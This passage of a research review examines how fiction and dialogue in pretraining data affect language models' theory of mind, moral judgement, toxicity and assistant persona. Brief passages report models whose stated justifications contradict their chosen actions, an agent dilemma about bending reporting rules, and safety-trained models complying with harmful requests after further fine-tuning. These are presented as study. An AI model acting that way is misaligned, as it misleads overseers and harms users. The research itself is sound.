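| Grammar | 56.1 | 72.2 |
| Grammar, using words found in the transcripts | 65.5 | 77.7 |
| Language understanding, after further training | 51.8 | 67.9 |
| Basic world knowledge | 50.2 | 51.9 |
| Choosing the fitting reply | 64.3 | 58.1 |

The dialogue model was much worse at grammar, and unfamiliar vocabulary explains only part of the deficit. On world knowledge, both models scored close to the 50% expected from guessing.

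The model clearly succeeded only on the last test, in which it had to tell a child's real reply from a random remark by a child. After an adult says "pull the string", for example, the real reply is "and where do they hook it?" and the random one is "do you know what it was?" Padovani and colleagues matched the two replies for length and excluded real replies that repeated the adult's words, so the model couldn't succeed by looking for repetition.

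Recognising a fitting reply is a conversational skill, but it seldom requires knowing what the other person believes. Noticing that both turns are about the same thing, such as string, is usually enough. The test also came from the same collection of transcripts as the dialogue model's training text, whereas only about 30% of the mixed collection was speech addressed to children. The dialogue model may therefore have done better partly because it was trained on more conversation with toddlers. Almost anyone would get some items wrong, such as the one where the correct answer to "I think they just throw it on the side" is "you know what Mom?"

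Extra training to prefer real replies over random ones raised the score to 68.4%. When another language model wrote the preferred replies, the score reached only 64.9%, hardly better than before the extra training. The model-written replies were tidy and plausible, but evidently not much like what children say.

A later experiment suggests that adding more transcripts of the same kind would fix the other weaknesses only slowly. In *Baby Scale*, Feng, Tan and Frank (2026) trained models on speech recorded by cameras that young children wore in 20 English-speaking families. They trained on each family's speech separately and on all of it combined, about 2.8 million tokens. One of their models scored 58% on grammar when trained on the most talkative family's speech and 67% when trained on all 20 families'. On a test of basic world knowledge that includes social situations, it scored about 50%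 either way, which is no better than chance.

Feng and colleagues repeated each run five times. For the most talkative family, grammar scores typically varied by about three points between runs on identical text. Scores should vary less for larger models trained on far more text, but this variation is still a reason to be cautious about differences of a point or less between the models that Myntti and colleagues trained only once.

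These small models can't show what an ordinary model would lose without dialogue. They learned from talk with toddlers, which contains few of the hints, evasions and white lies that adults use with one another, and they had no other text to teach them about the world. Such talk is also scarce. The largest public archive of children's conversations has about 29 million words of English, while a single training run at the scale Myntti and colleagues used needs 100 billion tokens. Any serious test of dialogue will have to rely mainly on forums, subtitles and conversations between adults.

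## Effects on theory of mind and social reasoning

Roland and So ran the closest thing to a direct test of what a language model learns from novels. They trained two small models on 2 billion words each. The Wiki Model was trained only on Wikipedia, while the Full Model was trained on 1.5 billion words of Wikipedia and 500 million words of novels, mostly genre fiction such as romance and fantasy. This is a real ablation, with more Wikipedia text replacing the novels. However, Roland and So measured how well the models predict words, which is a different task from inferring what someone believes.

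### What novels added to BERT

Both models use the design of BERT, which is trained to predict a hidden word in a passage from the words on both sides (masked-word prediction). In the made-up example "She rolled her ___ at him", the words "at him" help rule out "sleeves".

Roland and So hid words in passages that neither model had trained on and counted how often each model's top guess was right:

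| Test passages | Wiki Model | Full Model |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia articles | 65% | 63% |
| Novels | 54% | 66% |

Training on a quarter less Wikipedia text lowered the Full Model's score on Wikipedia by two points, while training on novels raised its score on novels by twelve. Roland and So put the gain on novels at 1.03 bits per word, so the Full Model typically gave the hidden word about twice as high a probability.

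As expected, the Full Model, which was trained on novels, was better at predicting novels. It was also better at predicting about two dozen words in Wikipedia articles, including the pronouns "you", "she" and "him", the modal verbs "could" and "would", and the mental-state verbs "know" and "want". Not all of these words relate to people, since the list also includes "scorer" and the pound sign. The Full Model was worse at predicting personal names. A name in an encyclopedia usually refers to a real person about whom facts are recorded, while a pronoun refers to someone the passage has already introduced. Training on novels seems to help a model keep track of people within a text.

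Roland and So also looked for the passages in unseen novels where training on fiction had helped most. The top passage from each of 50 authors had more than one character. In one, a man visiting a woman in hospital clenches his jaw, and she takes this as a sign that he wants to argue. Roland and So conclude that BERT learned how characters read one another's intentions.

That goes further than the evidence. To fill the gap in "What do you ___?", a model needs to know how people talk, but it doesn't need to know what wanting is. It can likewise guess "jaw" after "clenched his" without connecting a clenched jaw with an argument. In the Wikipedia test passages, "wouldn't" and "couldn't" appeared only inside quotation marks, so part of what the Full Model learned was probably the style of quoted speech. Forums and blogs also use "you", "want" and "wouldn't" often, so a third model trained on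 blogs in place of the novels might have made the same gains.

The experiment therefore shows that novels teach a model language about minds, and this language may still be a step towards reasoning about minds. *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?* (2022) lists three kinds of language that psychologists have linked to such reasoning: verbs for mental states, back-and-forth conversation, and certain sentence structures. Novels contain many mental-state verbs and much conversation. The paper suggests training models on different collections of text, such as one made up mainly of dialogue, to find out which kind matters.

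### The false-belief test

In a story that the psychologists Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner published in 1983, Maxi and his mother put some chocolate in a blue cupboard. While Maxi is out playing, his mother moves the chocolate to a green cupboard. The question is where Maxi will look for it when he comes home.

Maxi last saw the chocolate in the blue cupboard and does not know that it is now in the green one, so he will look in the blue one. Anyone who answers with the chocolate's actual location will get this wrong. In the original study, none of the three-year-olds answered correctly, compared with 57% of children aged four to six and 86% of those aged six to nine.

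A base model can take the test by completing a sentence. The researcher ends the story with "Maxi looks for the chocolate in the" and compares the probabilities of the two locations:

log-odds = log₂ [p(first location) / p(final location)].

If the model gives "blue" a probability of 0.30 and "green" 0.15, the log-odds are +1 and the answer counts as correct. In a matching true-belief story, Maxi stays and watches his mother move the chocolate, so the log-odds should be negative. Both versions are needed because a model that always favoured the first location would get every false-belief story right without using any information about what Maxi saw.

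Several research groups now use the same set of 192 passages, made from 12 stories with 16 versions each. The versions differ in whether the character sees the object being moved, whether the last sentence says what the character "thinks" or only what they do, and the order in which the passage mentions the locations. In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) gave the passages to 41 open-weight models. People had answered 82.7% correctly. The best models reached 74.5%, but the average was only 56.4%, against 50% for guessing. The character's knowledge reliably shifted the log-odds between the two locations in just 14 of the models. Accuracy rose by about eight percentage points for every tenfold increase in parameters.

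### Passing without tracking beliefs

A model can also get these questions right for the wrong reasons, the simplest being that it has seen the story before. In another classic test, somebody finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate" and wrongly believes it contains chocolate. The psychologist Tomer Ullman made the bag transparent, so the person could see the popcorn. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that GPT-3.5 often passed the original test but failed the altered one, apparently because it was completing a familiar story.

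The word "thinks" gives models a subtler shortcut. *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* reports that models do better on false-belief passages that end "John thinks the book is in the" than on those that end "John goes to get the book from the". The pattern reverses on true-belief passages. A likely reason is that people tend to write "Alex thinks the shop is open" when they doubt it, and "Alex knows the shop is open" when they don't. A model can learn that what follows "thinks" is often untrue, which gives the right answer when the character is mistaken. In that study, larger models tended to score higher on false-belief passages and lower on true-belief ones.

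Trott and colleagues tested 41 models and found that the word "thinks" also affects people's answers, about as much as it affects the average model's. But what the character had seen affected people's answers more than it affected any model's. Models evidently learn how people use "thinks" from ordinary text better than they learn to keep track of who knows what.

In *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026) found another sign of confusion in OLMo 2 13B, one of the best performers. They replaced the question about the absent character with one about the character who had moved the object. In Maxi's story, this would mean asking where his mother thinks the chocolate is, which she knows because she moved it. Yet the model leaned towards the old location when the other character had missed the move, and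 the word "thinks" strengthened this tendency.

This complicates experiments that remove fiction from the training data. Novels often report what characters thought, believed and knew, so a model trained without them might learn less about what "thinks" implies. Its false-belief scores would then fall, though its true-belief scores might even improve. A researcher could wrongly conclude that the model had lost the ability to reason about beliefs, when it had only lost an association with the word.

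### Newly generated stories

One way to avoid memorised stories is to generate new ones. *Language Models Might Not Understand You* (Getachew and Saparov, 2025) introduced StorySim, a program that starts from a plan with a few fixed events and fills in the rest at random. Characters walk between rooms and can see one another only when they are in the same room. Suppose Bob meets Alice in room 3 and sees her leave for room 5. If she later moves to room 1 while Bob is elsewhere, he should still think she is in room 5.

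GPT-4 and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored 100% on the classic Sally-Anne story, in which Anne hides a toy that Sally left on the bed. On random stories of the same length, GPT-4 scored 75% and DeepSeek-R1 scored 87%. Twelve students who answered questions about StorySim stories averaged 96%.

Getachew and Saparov have since tested newer models on stories with 100 events and questions such as "Where does Bob think Charlie thinks Alice is?" For comparison, they asked where Alice went when Bob and Charlie were in the same room as her, which concerns the same moment but doesn't mention anyone's beliefs. Every model did much worse on the belief questions. On those, GPT-5.4, tested in March 2026, beat the three-year-old GPT-4 by only nine points.

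In a related set of experiments, models often wrongly named the first room where the characters had met, which looks like a shortcut. But GPT-4 often replied that it didn't have enough information, and DeepSeek-R1 often ran out of space while retracing the story. These failures have more to do with keeping track of events than with understanding people. Few novels require readers to follow a hundred moves between numbered rooms, so StorySim is a good check against memorisation but may miss much of what fiction teaches.

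Better notes do improve models' scores. *Social World Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used the reasoning model o3 to turn each story into a step-by-step record of what every character saw, did and thought, then gave other models this record along with the story. GPT-4o's score on ToMi, an older set of false-belief stories, rose from 81% to 93%. On FANToM, in which people join and leave a conversation, o1's score rose from 42% to 62%. Since o3 wrote the notes, part of GPT-4o's gain may come from the stronger model's interpretation of the stories. Still, the weaker models could evidently use information about who saw what when the notes spelled it out.

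Zhou and colleagues argue that models struggle with theory of mind partly because stories mention only the important events and leave most mental states for the reader to infer. If so, novels might be unusually helpful, since many spell out what characters are thinking. But a novel that explains every character's thoughts also gives a model less training in inferring them.

### Whether reasoning makes models more reliable

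Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer, and developers train them by rewarding correct answers. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) wrote 14 new questions based on Ullman's alterations and gave them to several such models. Claude scored 10 out of 14 with reasoning on and 7 with it off.

With reasoning on, Claude lost four points, all on two kinds of alteration that no other model fully solved either. One was the transparent container. In an example of the other, Adu puts a flower on a chest and goes to school, and Lin moves it to the top of a suitcase. The flower is in plain sight there, so Adu should see it on coming home. In its reasoning, Claude called the story a "classic false belief task" and concluded that Adu would look on the chest. De Haan and colleagues suggest that models fail here because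 they can't picture the scene. Claude's reasoning supports a simpler explanation, that it recognised the usual story and gave the usual answer.

They also reproduce results showing how misleading a false-belief score can be on its own. These results come from older models tested on a reworded version of ToMi. Scores are percentages.

| Model | False belief | True belief | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
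| GPT-4o (no reasoning) | 38.5 | 80.5 | 59.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 62.5 | 65.5 | 64.0 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 90.5 | 38.5 | 64.5 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 99.5 | 28.5 | 64.0 |
| o1, low effort | 98.5 | 37.0 | 67.8 |
| o1, high effort | 97.0 | 49.0 | 73.0 |

With more reasoning, o3-mini's scores rose from moderate to almost perfect on false beliefs but fell by as much on true beliefs. It had become more likely to treat characters as mistaken, whether or not they were. More reasoning improved o1's scores by about five points on average.

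Gong, Li and colleagues (2026) are more sceptical in *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, which compares reasoning models with similar models that answer directly. The reasoning models did better on one set of theory-of-mind questions, worse on another and had mixed results on the third, HiToM, which includes questions about beliefs about beliefs about beliefs. On HiToM, o3 scored 84% at its lowest effort setting and 69% at its highest. Some reasoning models also did much better without the multiple-choice options, apparently because they had been comparing the options with the story instead of working out the answer.

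One of Gong and colleagues' findings may be partly an artefact of their token limit. DeepSeek-R1's wrong answers on HiToM clustered at lengths of around 8,000 to 10,000 characters, which they interpret as a sign that long reasoning leads models to wrong answers. But they limited answers to 2,048 tokens wherever a model allowed it, which is roughly 8,000 to 10,000 characters of English, so some of those answers may have been cut off before they were complete.

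How much reasoning training can help a model trained without fiction depends on whether it creates new abilities or only makes existing ones more dependable. De Haan and colleagues favour the second view, citing research in which reasoning training mostly helped models find answers that their base models could already reach in some attempts. If that is right, post-training can't fully replace what pretraining left out. A researcher could check by giving the fiction-free base model each question 100 times. If it does no better than guessing on the harder questions, it has little existing ability for reasoning training to strengthen.

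### Code, photographs and conversation

Even a model that does track beliefs may not have learned to do so from stories about people. Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, compared three kinds of problem that have the same structure:

- Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue and drives away. The owner moves it to Juniper Lane. Where would Alice go to find it?
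- A photographer takes a picture of the truck on Elm Avenue, and then the owner moves it. Where does the picture show it?
- A Python program stores a list called a. It then creates b, either as a separate copy (b = a.copy()) or as another name for the same list (b = a), and changes an item in a. What does b contain?

In each case, the model has to decide whether something reflects the old state of affairs or the new one.

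Researchers examined the attention heads in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another. They ran the model on two versions of a problem, copied one head's output from the first run into the second, and measured how much the answer changed. Some heads in the middle layers signaled that a belief was out of date, and heads in later layers retrieved the matching location. Largely the same middle-layer heads played this role in problems about photographs and code.

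Sahin and colleagues then calculated the average change in those heads between up-to-date and out-of-date cases, and added it to the model's activations while it read new stories about beliefs. The change measured on photographs shifted the model's answers 111% as much as the change measured on beliefs, and the change measured on code shifted them 75% as much. The change measured on beliefs transferred less well to code, where it had only 36% of the effect of the change measured on code itself.

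This is the best evidence yet that a model could pass false-belief tests without training on fiction. Code is plentiful, freely licensed and full of copied variables. However, Qwen presumably trained on plenty of stories too, and the experiment doesn't show which training text produced the shared heads. The problems were also very simple. Working out that Alice has missed a change is only part of understanding her, and Sahin and colleagues didn't test whether the same heads help a model recognise what she wants or why she is lying.

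Training on conversation may develop those abilities better than training on code. *On Emergent Social World Models* (Tsvilodub, Klumpp et al., 2026) studied the link between theory of mind and pragmatics, the ability to work out what people mean beyond what they literally say. For example, someone who says "It's cold in here" may want you to close the window. Across 48 models, scores on the two abilities correlated at 0.68, and theory-of-mind scores predicted pragmatics scores better than general language test scores did.

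The researchers also switched off up to 1% of the units in 20 of the models, choosing those whose responses differed most between stories about mental states and similar stories without them. This lowered scores on both theory of mind and pragmatics more than switching off the same number of inactive units did. If the two abilities rely on some of the same units, training on forum arguments full of irony and hints could help a model reason about false beliefs, and removing dialogue could weaken both abilities.

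Tsvilodub and colleagues call the evidence suggestive, which seems right because the damage to pragmatics was not clearly greater than the damage to general language skills. Switching off the units also made models worse at entity tracking, which means following where objects are as they move during a story. The shared part may therefore be a general ability to keep track of changes, much as Sahin and colleagues found. Entity tracking was also one of the few standard tests on which Padovani and colleagues' dialogue-only model did better than their mixed-text model, perhaps because talk with toddlers is largely about where things are.

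### The comparison with human readers

The idea that fiction teaches people about other minds is much older than language models. *Reading Literary Fiction Improves Theory of Mind* (Kidd and Castano, 2013) reports five experiments in which people read a short piece of literary fiction or something else, such as non-fiction or a popular novel. They then looked at 36 photographs of people's eyes and chose the word that best described each person's state of mind. In the first experiment, readers of literary fiction got about two more right than readers of non-fiction.

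Other researchers have struggled to repeat this. Maria Eugenia Panero and colleagues (2016) combined data from three research groups, with nearly 800 participants, and found no benefit from reading a single literary passage. In 2018, a large project that repeated 21 social-science experiments from *Nature* and *Science* also failed to reproduce the result. That same year, David Dodell-Feder and Diana Tamir pooled 14 experiments in *Fiction Reading Has a Small Positive Impact on Social Cognition* and found an average benefit of about 0.15 standard deviations, so a typical fiction reader would do better than about 56% of the comparison group. Lena Wimmer and colleagues (2024) found almost the same average benefit in a larger meta-analysis that covered a wider range of mental abilities.

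These experiments provide little evidence for or against an effect of fiction in pretraining. Their participants were adults with decades of social experience, so a few pages of Chekhov could add only so much. A model starts with random parameters and may train on tens of thousands of novels. The experiments more closely resemble putting a short story in a trained model's prompt, which nobody expects to show what novels contributed to its training.

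Lifelong reading is a better comparison. In Panero's data, people who recognised more authors' names, a common measure of how much someone reads, did score higher on the photographs. But this may be because people who are curious about others read more novels. Reading also builds vocabulary, which helps on a test where the answers include words like "aghast" and "despondent". The results from Québec literature and BERT suggest that the same problem arises with models.

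Research on children may be more relevant, because their understanding of other minds is still developing. Trott and colleagues cite training studies suggesting that exposure to particular kinds of language, such as talk about mental states, can improve that understanding. Such language appears in everyday conversation as well as in novels, so the human evidence gives some reason to think that language about minds matters, but very little that it has to be fiction.

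### Tests for a model trained without fiction or dialogue

Four years after the proposal to compare training collections, no published ablation of fiction or dialogue appears to include a false-belief test. The closest study is *BabyReasoningBench* (2026), which tested two small models trained only on speech addressed to children. The model trained on ten times as much text did better on several tasks about causes and physical objects, but both models still had difficulty working out what people believe. Without a comparison model trained on stories, the study can't show whether this difficulty came from the kind of text or the small size of the models.

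Model size makes this effect hard to test. Rivière and colleagues tested OLMo 2 models at different points in pretraining, along with Pythia, a family of models trained on about a tenth as much text. Pythia models of every size stayed at chance, as did the smallest OLMo 2 model. Only the OLMo 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters improved, and not until late in pretraining. Models at a scale affordable for a first experiment would almost certainly perform at chance, whether or not their training data included novels. A researcher would have to either pay for much larger models or look for small shifts in the log-odds, which can appear before a model starts answering correctly.

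The 192 standard passages, made from only 12 stories, are also too few to detect any but large differences. With 5,000 newly generated stories, a difference of about two points would be statistically significant. Each story should have a true-belief and a false-belief version, and the model should get credit only for answering both correctly. A model that always chooses the first location would then score zero instead of 50%.

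A useful set of tests would range from problems that involve no minds to ones that depend on motives and feelings. The predictions below are inferences from the studies above and assume the models are large enough to do better than chance.

| Test | If fiction and dialogue are needed | If other writing about people can replace them |
|---|---|---|
| Outdated photographs and copied variables | No change | No change |
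| Paired true-belief and false-belief stories | Lower scores, even with blogs as the refill | Lower scores only with a refill such as patents |
| Lies, white lies and double bluffs | Lower scores, especially without fiction | Lower scores only with a refill such as patents |
| Sarcasm, hints and indirect requests | Lower scores, especially without dialogue | Lower scores only with a refill such as patents |

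The photograph and variable tests are controls: lower scores on them would mean that the model had become worse at keeping track of changes in general. If scores on the paired belief stories stay steady whatever text replaces the removed data, while scores on lies and sarcasm fall, that would fit the findings of Sahin and colleagues: the model can learn from code or other text that a belief is out of date, but needs writing about people to learn why somebody would hide the truth. Training one more model with all the novels but no code would test this directly, because its scores on belief stories should fall.

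Questions about lies, bluffs and sarcasm can follow the format of the Strange Stories, a psychological test in which the reader explains why a character said something untrue. GPT-5 answered all of de Haan's Strange Stories questions perfectly, so the format is too easy to distinguish between the best models, but it should suit a model with 7 billion parameters. Half the questions should avoid verbs such as "think" and "believe". If a model trained without fiction does worse only when those verbs appear, it has probably lost some of the language used to describe minds but not the ability to reason about them.

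The researcher should then repeat these tests after post-training. If the gap closes on belief stories but not on lies and sarcasm, post-training has taught the models to solve a puzzle with a fixed structure. If both gaps close on stories unlike any in the post-training data, that would be much better evidence that a model can learn about people without novels.

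## Effects on moral judgement

Whether an act was wrong often depends on what the person believed at the time. In a story by the psychologist Liane Young and her colleagues, Grace is touring a chemical plant and puts white powder from a container marked "sugar" into her friend's coffee. The powder is poison, and the friend dies. Most people excuse Grace, but they wouldn't if the container had been marked "toxic". Tsvilodub and colleagues included stories about responsibility when they searched for the units that models use for theory of mind. A model that loses track of beliefs will probably misjudge some acts, but it can also misjudge acts for reasons unrelated to beliefs.

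### Knowing, reasoning and acting

A model may know what people approve of without being able to reason to a moral judgement, and it may reach the right judgement without acting on it. Removing fiction or dialogue could affect one of these abilities without affecting the others.

*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) tests how closely language models match the share of people who find a behaviour acceptable. It uses 1,618 dilemmas from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict, such as refusing to pay for a brother's graduate school, and ask whether they were in the wrong. The best single models were off by 25 percentage points on average. They did well when nearly all commenters agreed, but were off by about 34 points when opinion was evenly split.

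*MoReBench* (2025) grades models on their moral reasoning, whichever verdict they reach. Its 53 experts in moral philosophy wrote about 23,000 criteria for 1,000 dilemmas. In one dilemma about an AI chess tutor, a good answer has to connect the coaches' worry that students will stop thinking for themselves with the risk that they will then lose tournament games. GPT-5-mini made this connection, but Gemini 2.5 Pro did not. To check for bias, experts wrote strong arguments for opposite choices in 30 of the dilemmas, and the two sets of arguments scored almost the same. On average, 14 models from 2025 met 81% of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice, but only 48% of those about weighing one consideration against another.

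Acting is the hardest to test. Another *MoReBench* dilemma casts the model as a research agent that could get scarce medicine to sick children by bending the reporting rules. The model only has to work out what the agent should do, and its answer may not predict how it would act. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) describes models whose stated justifications systematically disagree with their chosen actions, regardless of their size or how they are prompted. A stricter test would let the agent file the report and check whether it is accurate.

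### Moral content in novels and advice forums

Novels often show an act, its motive, the harm it does and another character's condemnation of it within a few pages. Many of these acts are small cruelties that would never reach a court or a newspaper. In *Emma*, for example, the heroine shows off at a picnic by joking about how many dull things the talkative Miss Bates is bound to say. Miss Bates, who is poor and has always admired Emma, is visibly hurt. Mr Knightley later tells Emma that it was badly done, and she cries on the way home.

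Advice forums are probably better material than novels for learning how facts lead to a verdict, because a novel's verdict may never be explicit. On r/AmItheAsshole, commenters judge each post with a label, and most then give their reasons. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) explains the labels: YTA means the person who posted was in the wrong, NTA means they weren't, ESH means everyone behaved badly, NAH means nobody did, and INFO means the commenter needs to know more. Russo and colleagues found about 22,000 posts from six months of 2024, with 684,000 direct replies, or roughly 30 per post.

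Training on forums evidently doesn't give a model the full range of the commenters' reasons, though. Russo and colleagues sorted the values that people and models mentioned into 60 groups. The ten most common groups made up 35% of people's mentions and 82% of models', even though developers train extensively on Reddit. Post-training may have narrowed the range. If so, removing forums from pretraining would make less difference than you'd expect from their content.

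### What other texts would still teach

Court opinions are the closest substitute for the forums. A judge sets out the facts, considers what the defendant knew and intended, and gives a decision with reasons. Court opinions are also in the public domain in the United States, and the Common Pile includes them. However, the law doesn't cover most lies, broken promises and insults, and many opinions deal mainly with procedure.

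Sermons cover everyday conduct and often illustrate it with stories. Sermons in public-domain books reflect the morals of their time, so a model might learn that a wife should obey her husband. An encyclopedia describes moral theories and customs but usually avoids passing judgement. A model trained on these sources would probably know that betrayal is wrong and be able to explain utilitarianism. It would have far fewer examples of someone deciding whether to tell a friend that her husband is cheating than a model also trained on fiction and dialogue.

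There is some older evidence that religious and legal texts carry moral information a machine can learn. Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2020), in *The Moral Choice Machine*, used a program that turns each sentence into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They compared a question such as "Should I kill people?" with two opposite answers:

moral score = cos(yes, question) − cos(no, question).

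The cosine is higher when two sentences are closer in meaning, so a negative score means that "No, I should not" fits better. Killing people scored below zero, and killing time scored above it. The scores differed depending on whether the program was retrained on religious texts, national constitutions, news or books from different centuries. But the method measures only which phrases belong together, not whether the program can weigh a motive against a consequence.

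Tracing a model's answers back to its training text hasn't settled which sources matter. Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *One Model, Many Morals*, searched OLMo 2 32B's training data for phrases from its answers to moral questions. Over 90% of the matching documents for English answers came from a general web crawl, but that crawl also supplied the great majority of the model's pretraining text. Only about 3% of the words in the answers overlapped with the matching passages, so the model was evidently not reciting verdicts, and the overlap was the same for right and wrong answers. As Farid and colleagues acknowledge, a match doesn't show that a document caused an answer, and a web crawl mixes short stories and forum threads with other kinds of text.

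### Moral distinctions during pretraining

Models learn simple moral distinctions very early in training. In *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) trained a probe on each of 37 versions of OLMo 2 1B saved during its first 76 billion tokens of training. Each probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations, was trained to distinguish sentences such as "She betrayed the woman" and "She greeted the woman". Average accuracy passed 70% after about 2 billion tokens.

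That result may reflect little more than vocabulary, so a harder set of pairs keeps the act the same and changes the motive, the person affected or the consequence. In one pair, a woman lies to her parents either to protect her younger brother or to humiliate him. The probe's accuracy on this set passed 70% after about 10 billion training tokens. A probe trained on three types of pair and tested on a fourth got 85% right on the finished model, compared with 60% for a classifier that saw only the words.

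The probe may be detecting something simpler than morality, because the worse act is often described with the more unpleasant word. It also can't show that the model uses this information to make moral judgements. The early timing doesn't rule out fiction as the source, because if 2% of those 10 billion tokens were fiction, they included the equivalent of about 1,500 novels. Still, a distinction that such a small model learns so quickly is probably common in many kinds of text.

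Two other studies also find that models organize moral concepts mostly during pretraining. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) also follows 37 early versions of OLMo 2 1B, and finds that this organization forms early and then mostly strengthens. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) covers seven families of models and concludes that post-training reorganizes this structure but does not create it. Post-training might therefore have less to build on if the pretraining data lacked moral content, but these studies did not test this, because all the models were pretrained on ordinary web text.

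Reblitz-Richardson also ran a small experiment that added moral stories. The researcher trained three copies of a very early version of the model, one on fables and fairy tales by Aesop, the Grimms and Andersen, one on bare rules such as "Stealing is wrong", and one on Darwin. The probe's accuracy hardly differed (74%, 75% and 75%), but the amount of random noise needed to push it below 60% did. After a correction for the scale of the activations, that amount was 1.37 for the rules and 1.75 and 1.87 for the other two.

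Fables therefore seem to produce a sturdier representation than rules, although the 95% confidence interval for the difference only just excludes zero (0.01 to 0.91). But the non-moral comparison text, by Darwin, also did better than the rules. This is probably because repeating the same sentence pattern thousands of times trains a model poorly, and any normal prose avoids the problem. The fables were also only about as long as two novels, so the experiment is weak evidence about what thousands of novels would do.

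### Removing and adding toxic text

Most experiments on morally dark text study toxicity, which roughly means insults, threats, profanity and sexually explicit language. When Longpre and colleagues removed books from the pretraining data, the resulting models were 6.2% less toxic but 1.3% worse at recognising toxicity. Filtering out toxic web pages led to the same trade-off.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, asked whether post-training changes that trade-off. They trained versions of OLMo 1B on about 20 billion tokens of clean web text and added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum notorious for abuse, in steps from 0% to 25%. They trained each version twice, then tried several ways of making the models less toxic, including steering, which shifts a model's activations away from toxicity as it generates text. The table gives toxicity scores from 0 to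 100 on one set of prompts.

| Treatment | Clean text only | With 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

The model trained on 4chan was more toxic to begin with but less toxic after every treatment. Strong steering made it noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text, while weak steering had very little effect on this. Beyond 10%, adding more 4chan data made the steered models more toxic again.

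Li and colleagues' explanation concerns how a model stores concepts. A model has more concepts than dimensions to store them in, so their directions overlap. They define the entanglement of concept i as its largest overlap with any other:

Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ|, over all j ≠ i,

where each v is a direction of length 1. In a toy model, a concept that was rare in the training data was more entangled, and adding examples separated it from the others. If toxicity has its own clear direction, steering can suppress it without disturbing much else.

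By analogy, a model trained on many stories of cruelty might be easier to train out of cruelty. The analogy is loose, because 4chan contains plenty of abuse but little thoughtful condemnation of it, whereas novels usually contain both. Toxicity is also more a matter of language than conduct, and a toxicity filter would catch no word in Emma's joke or in a swindler's polite letter. Finally, 4chan is dialogue, and Li and colleagues didn't train a model with the same amount of civil forum discussion, so some of the benefit may have come from adding conversation.

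In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tested whether models comply with harmful requests, which is closer to conduct than to judgement. They scored web text for harmfulness and trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different selections of it. All the models then had the same type of safety training, followed by a little extra training on school maths problems. Straight after safety training, the models complied with almost no harmful requests, and differences between them appeared only after the maths training.

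| Pretraining text | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest text | 43.8% |
| With riskier text rewritten to add context | 33.6% |
| Also with examples of refusals | 25.1% |
| Also with moral education | 20.0% |

Removing all harmful text from the training data made the model less safe. Maini and colleagues think this happened because the model never learned to recognise harmful patterns, but the filter also narrowed the training text, which could have reduced safety by itself. Moral education lowered the rate by 5.1 points and the refusals lowered it by 8.5, although Maini and colleagues credit moral education with the largest gain. The order in which they added the ingredients may have affected both figures.

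This experiment is more relevant to fiction than the one with 4chan, because the added text combines wrongdoing with reasons why it is wrong. In one example, a web page about a postcard of a lynching became an invented conversation in which a parent explains the picture to a child, much like a scene in a children's book. However, the moral education material also helped, and it consisted of articles, so a condemnation may not need a story around it. Another language model, presumably trained on many novels, wrote all this text.

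### Whether fiction teaches bad conduct

Some developers might see removing novels as a benefit, because fiction is full of murder, seduction and fraud, often described from the point of view of someone who enjoys it. Next-word prediction rewards a model as much for continuing a villain's lies as for continuing the rebuke. A model may also never process a crime and its condemnation together, because developers often cut long documents into pieces of a few thousand tokens. In *Crime and Punishment*, for example, Raskolnikov kills two women early in the book and confesses hundreds of pages later.

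The usual argument for keeping fiction that depicts manipulation is that a model has to know what manipulation looks like to recognise or refuse it. The results from 4chan and from the safest web text both support this, at least for models that are later post-trained. Removing novels also wouldn't prevent a model from learning about crimes, since news reports, histories and court records describe the same ones. The argument is weaker for base models, which become more toxic, and the worse results above 10% 4chan data suggest that the amount matters. Stories about AI systems that misbehave are a special case because they give the model a character to copy. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) examines this case.

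Removing fiction looks like a poor way to make a model behave better, but nobody has tested this directly, and no published ablation of fiction or dialogue appears to include a test of moral judgement. A direct test would compare the four models of the two-by-two design, replacing the removed text with court cases and sermons in one version and with patents in another. Both before and after identical post-training, each model should judge newly written pairs of stories that differ only in a character's motive or belief, predict how people would divide over everyday conflicts, and then act as an agent in a task where it could do wrong.

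## Effects on persona and character consistency

A model that can judge a character's conduct can usually also write the character's next line, and developers build assistants on this second ability. Removing fiction could change the assistant's default character, the one users meet when they open a chatbot. It could also make the model worse at staying in any character, including one a user has just invented. Researchers know a fair amount about where the default character comes from but much less about what makes a model good at staying in character.

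### The persona selection model

The most developed account of the default character is the persona selection model of Marks and colleagues. It has three premises:

1. Pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, including real people, fictional people, and both real and fictional AI systems.
2. Post-training selects one character, the Assistant, and refines it.
3. The Assistant inherits traits from the characters it draws on, including traits that nobody trained it to have.

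In its strictest form, the second premise treats post-training as an application of Bayes' rule. If k is a possible character, x is a user's request and y is the answer in a training example, then

P(k | x, y) ∝ P(y | x, k) × P(k | x).

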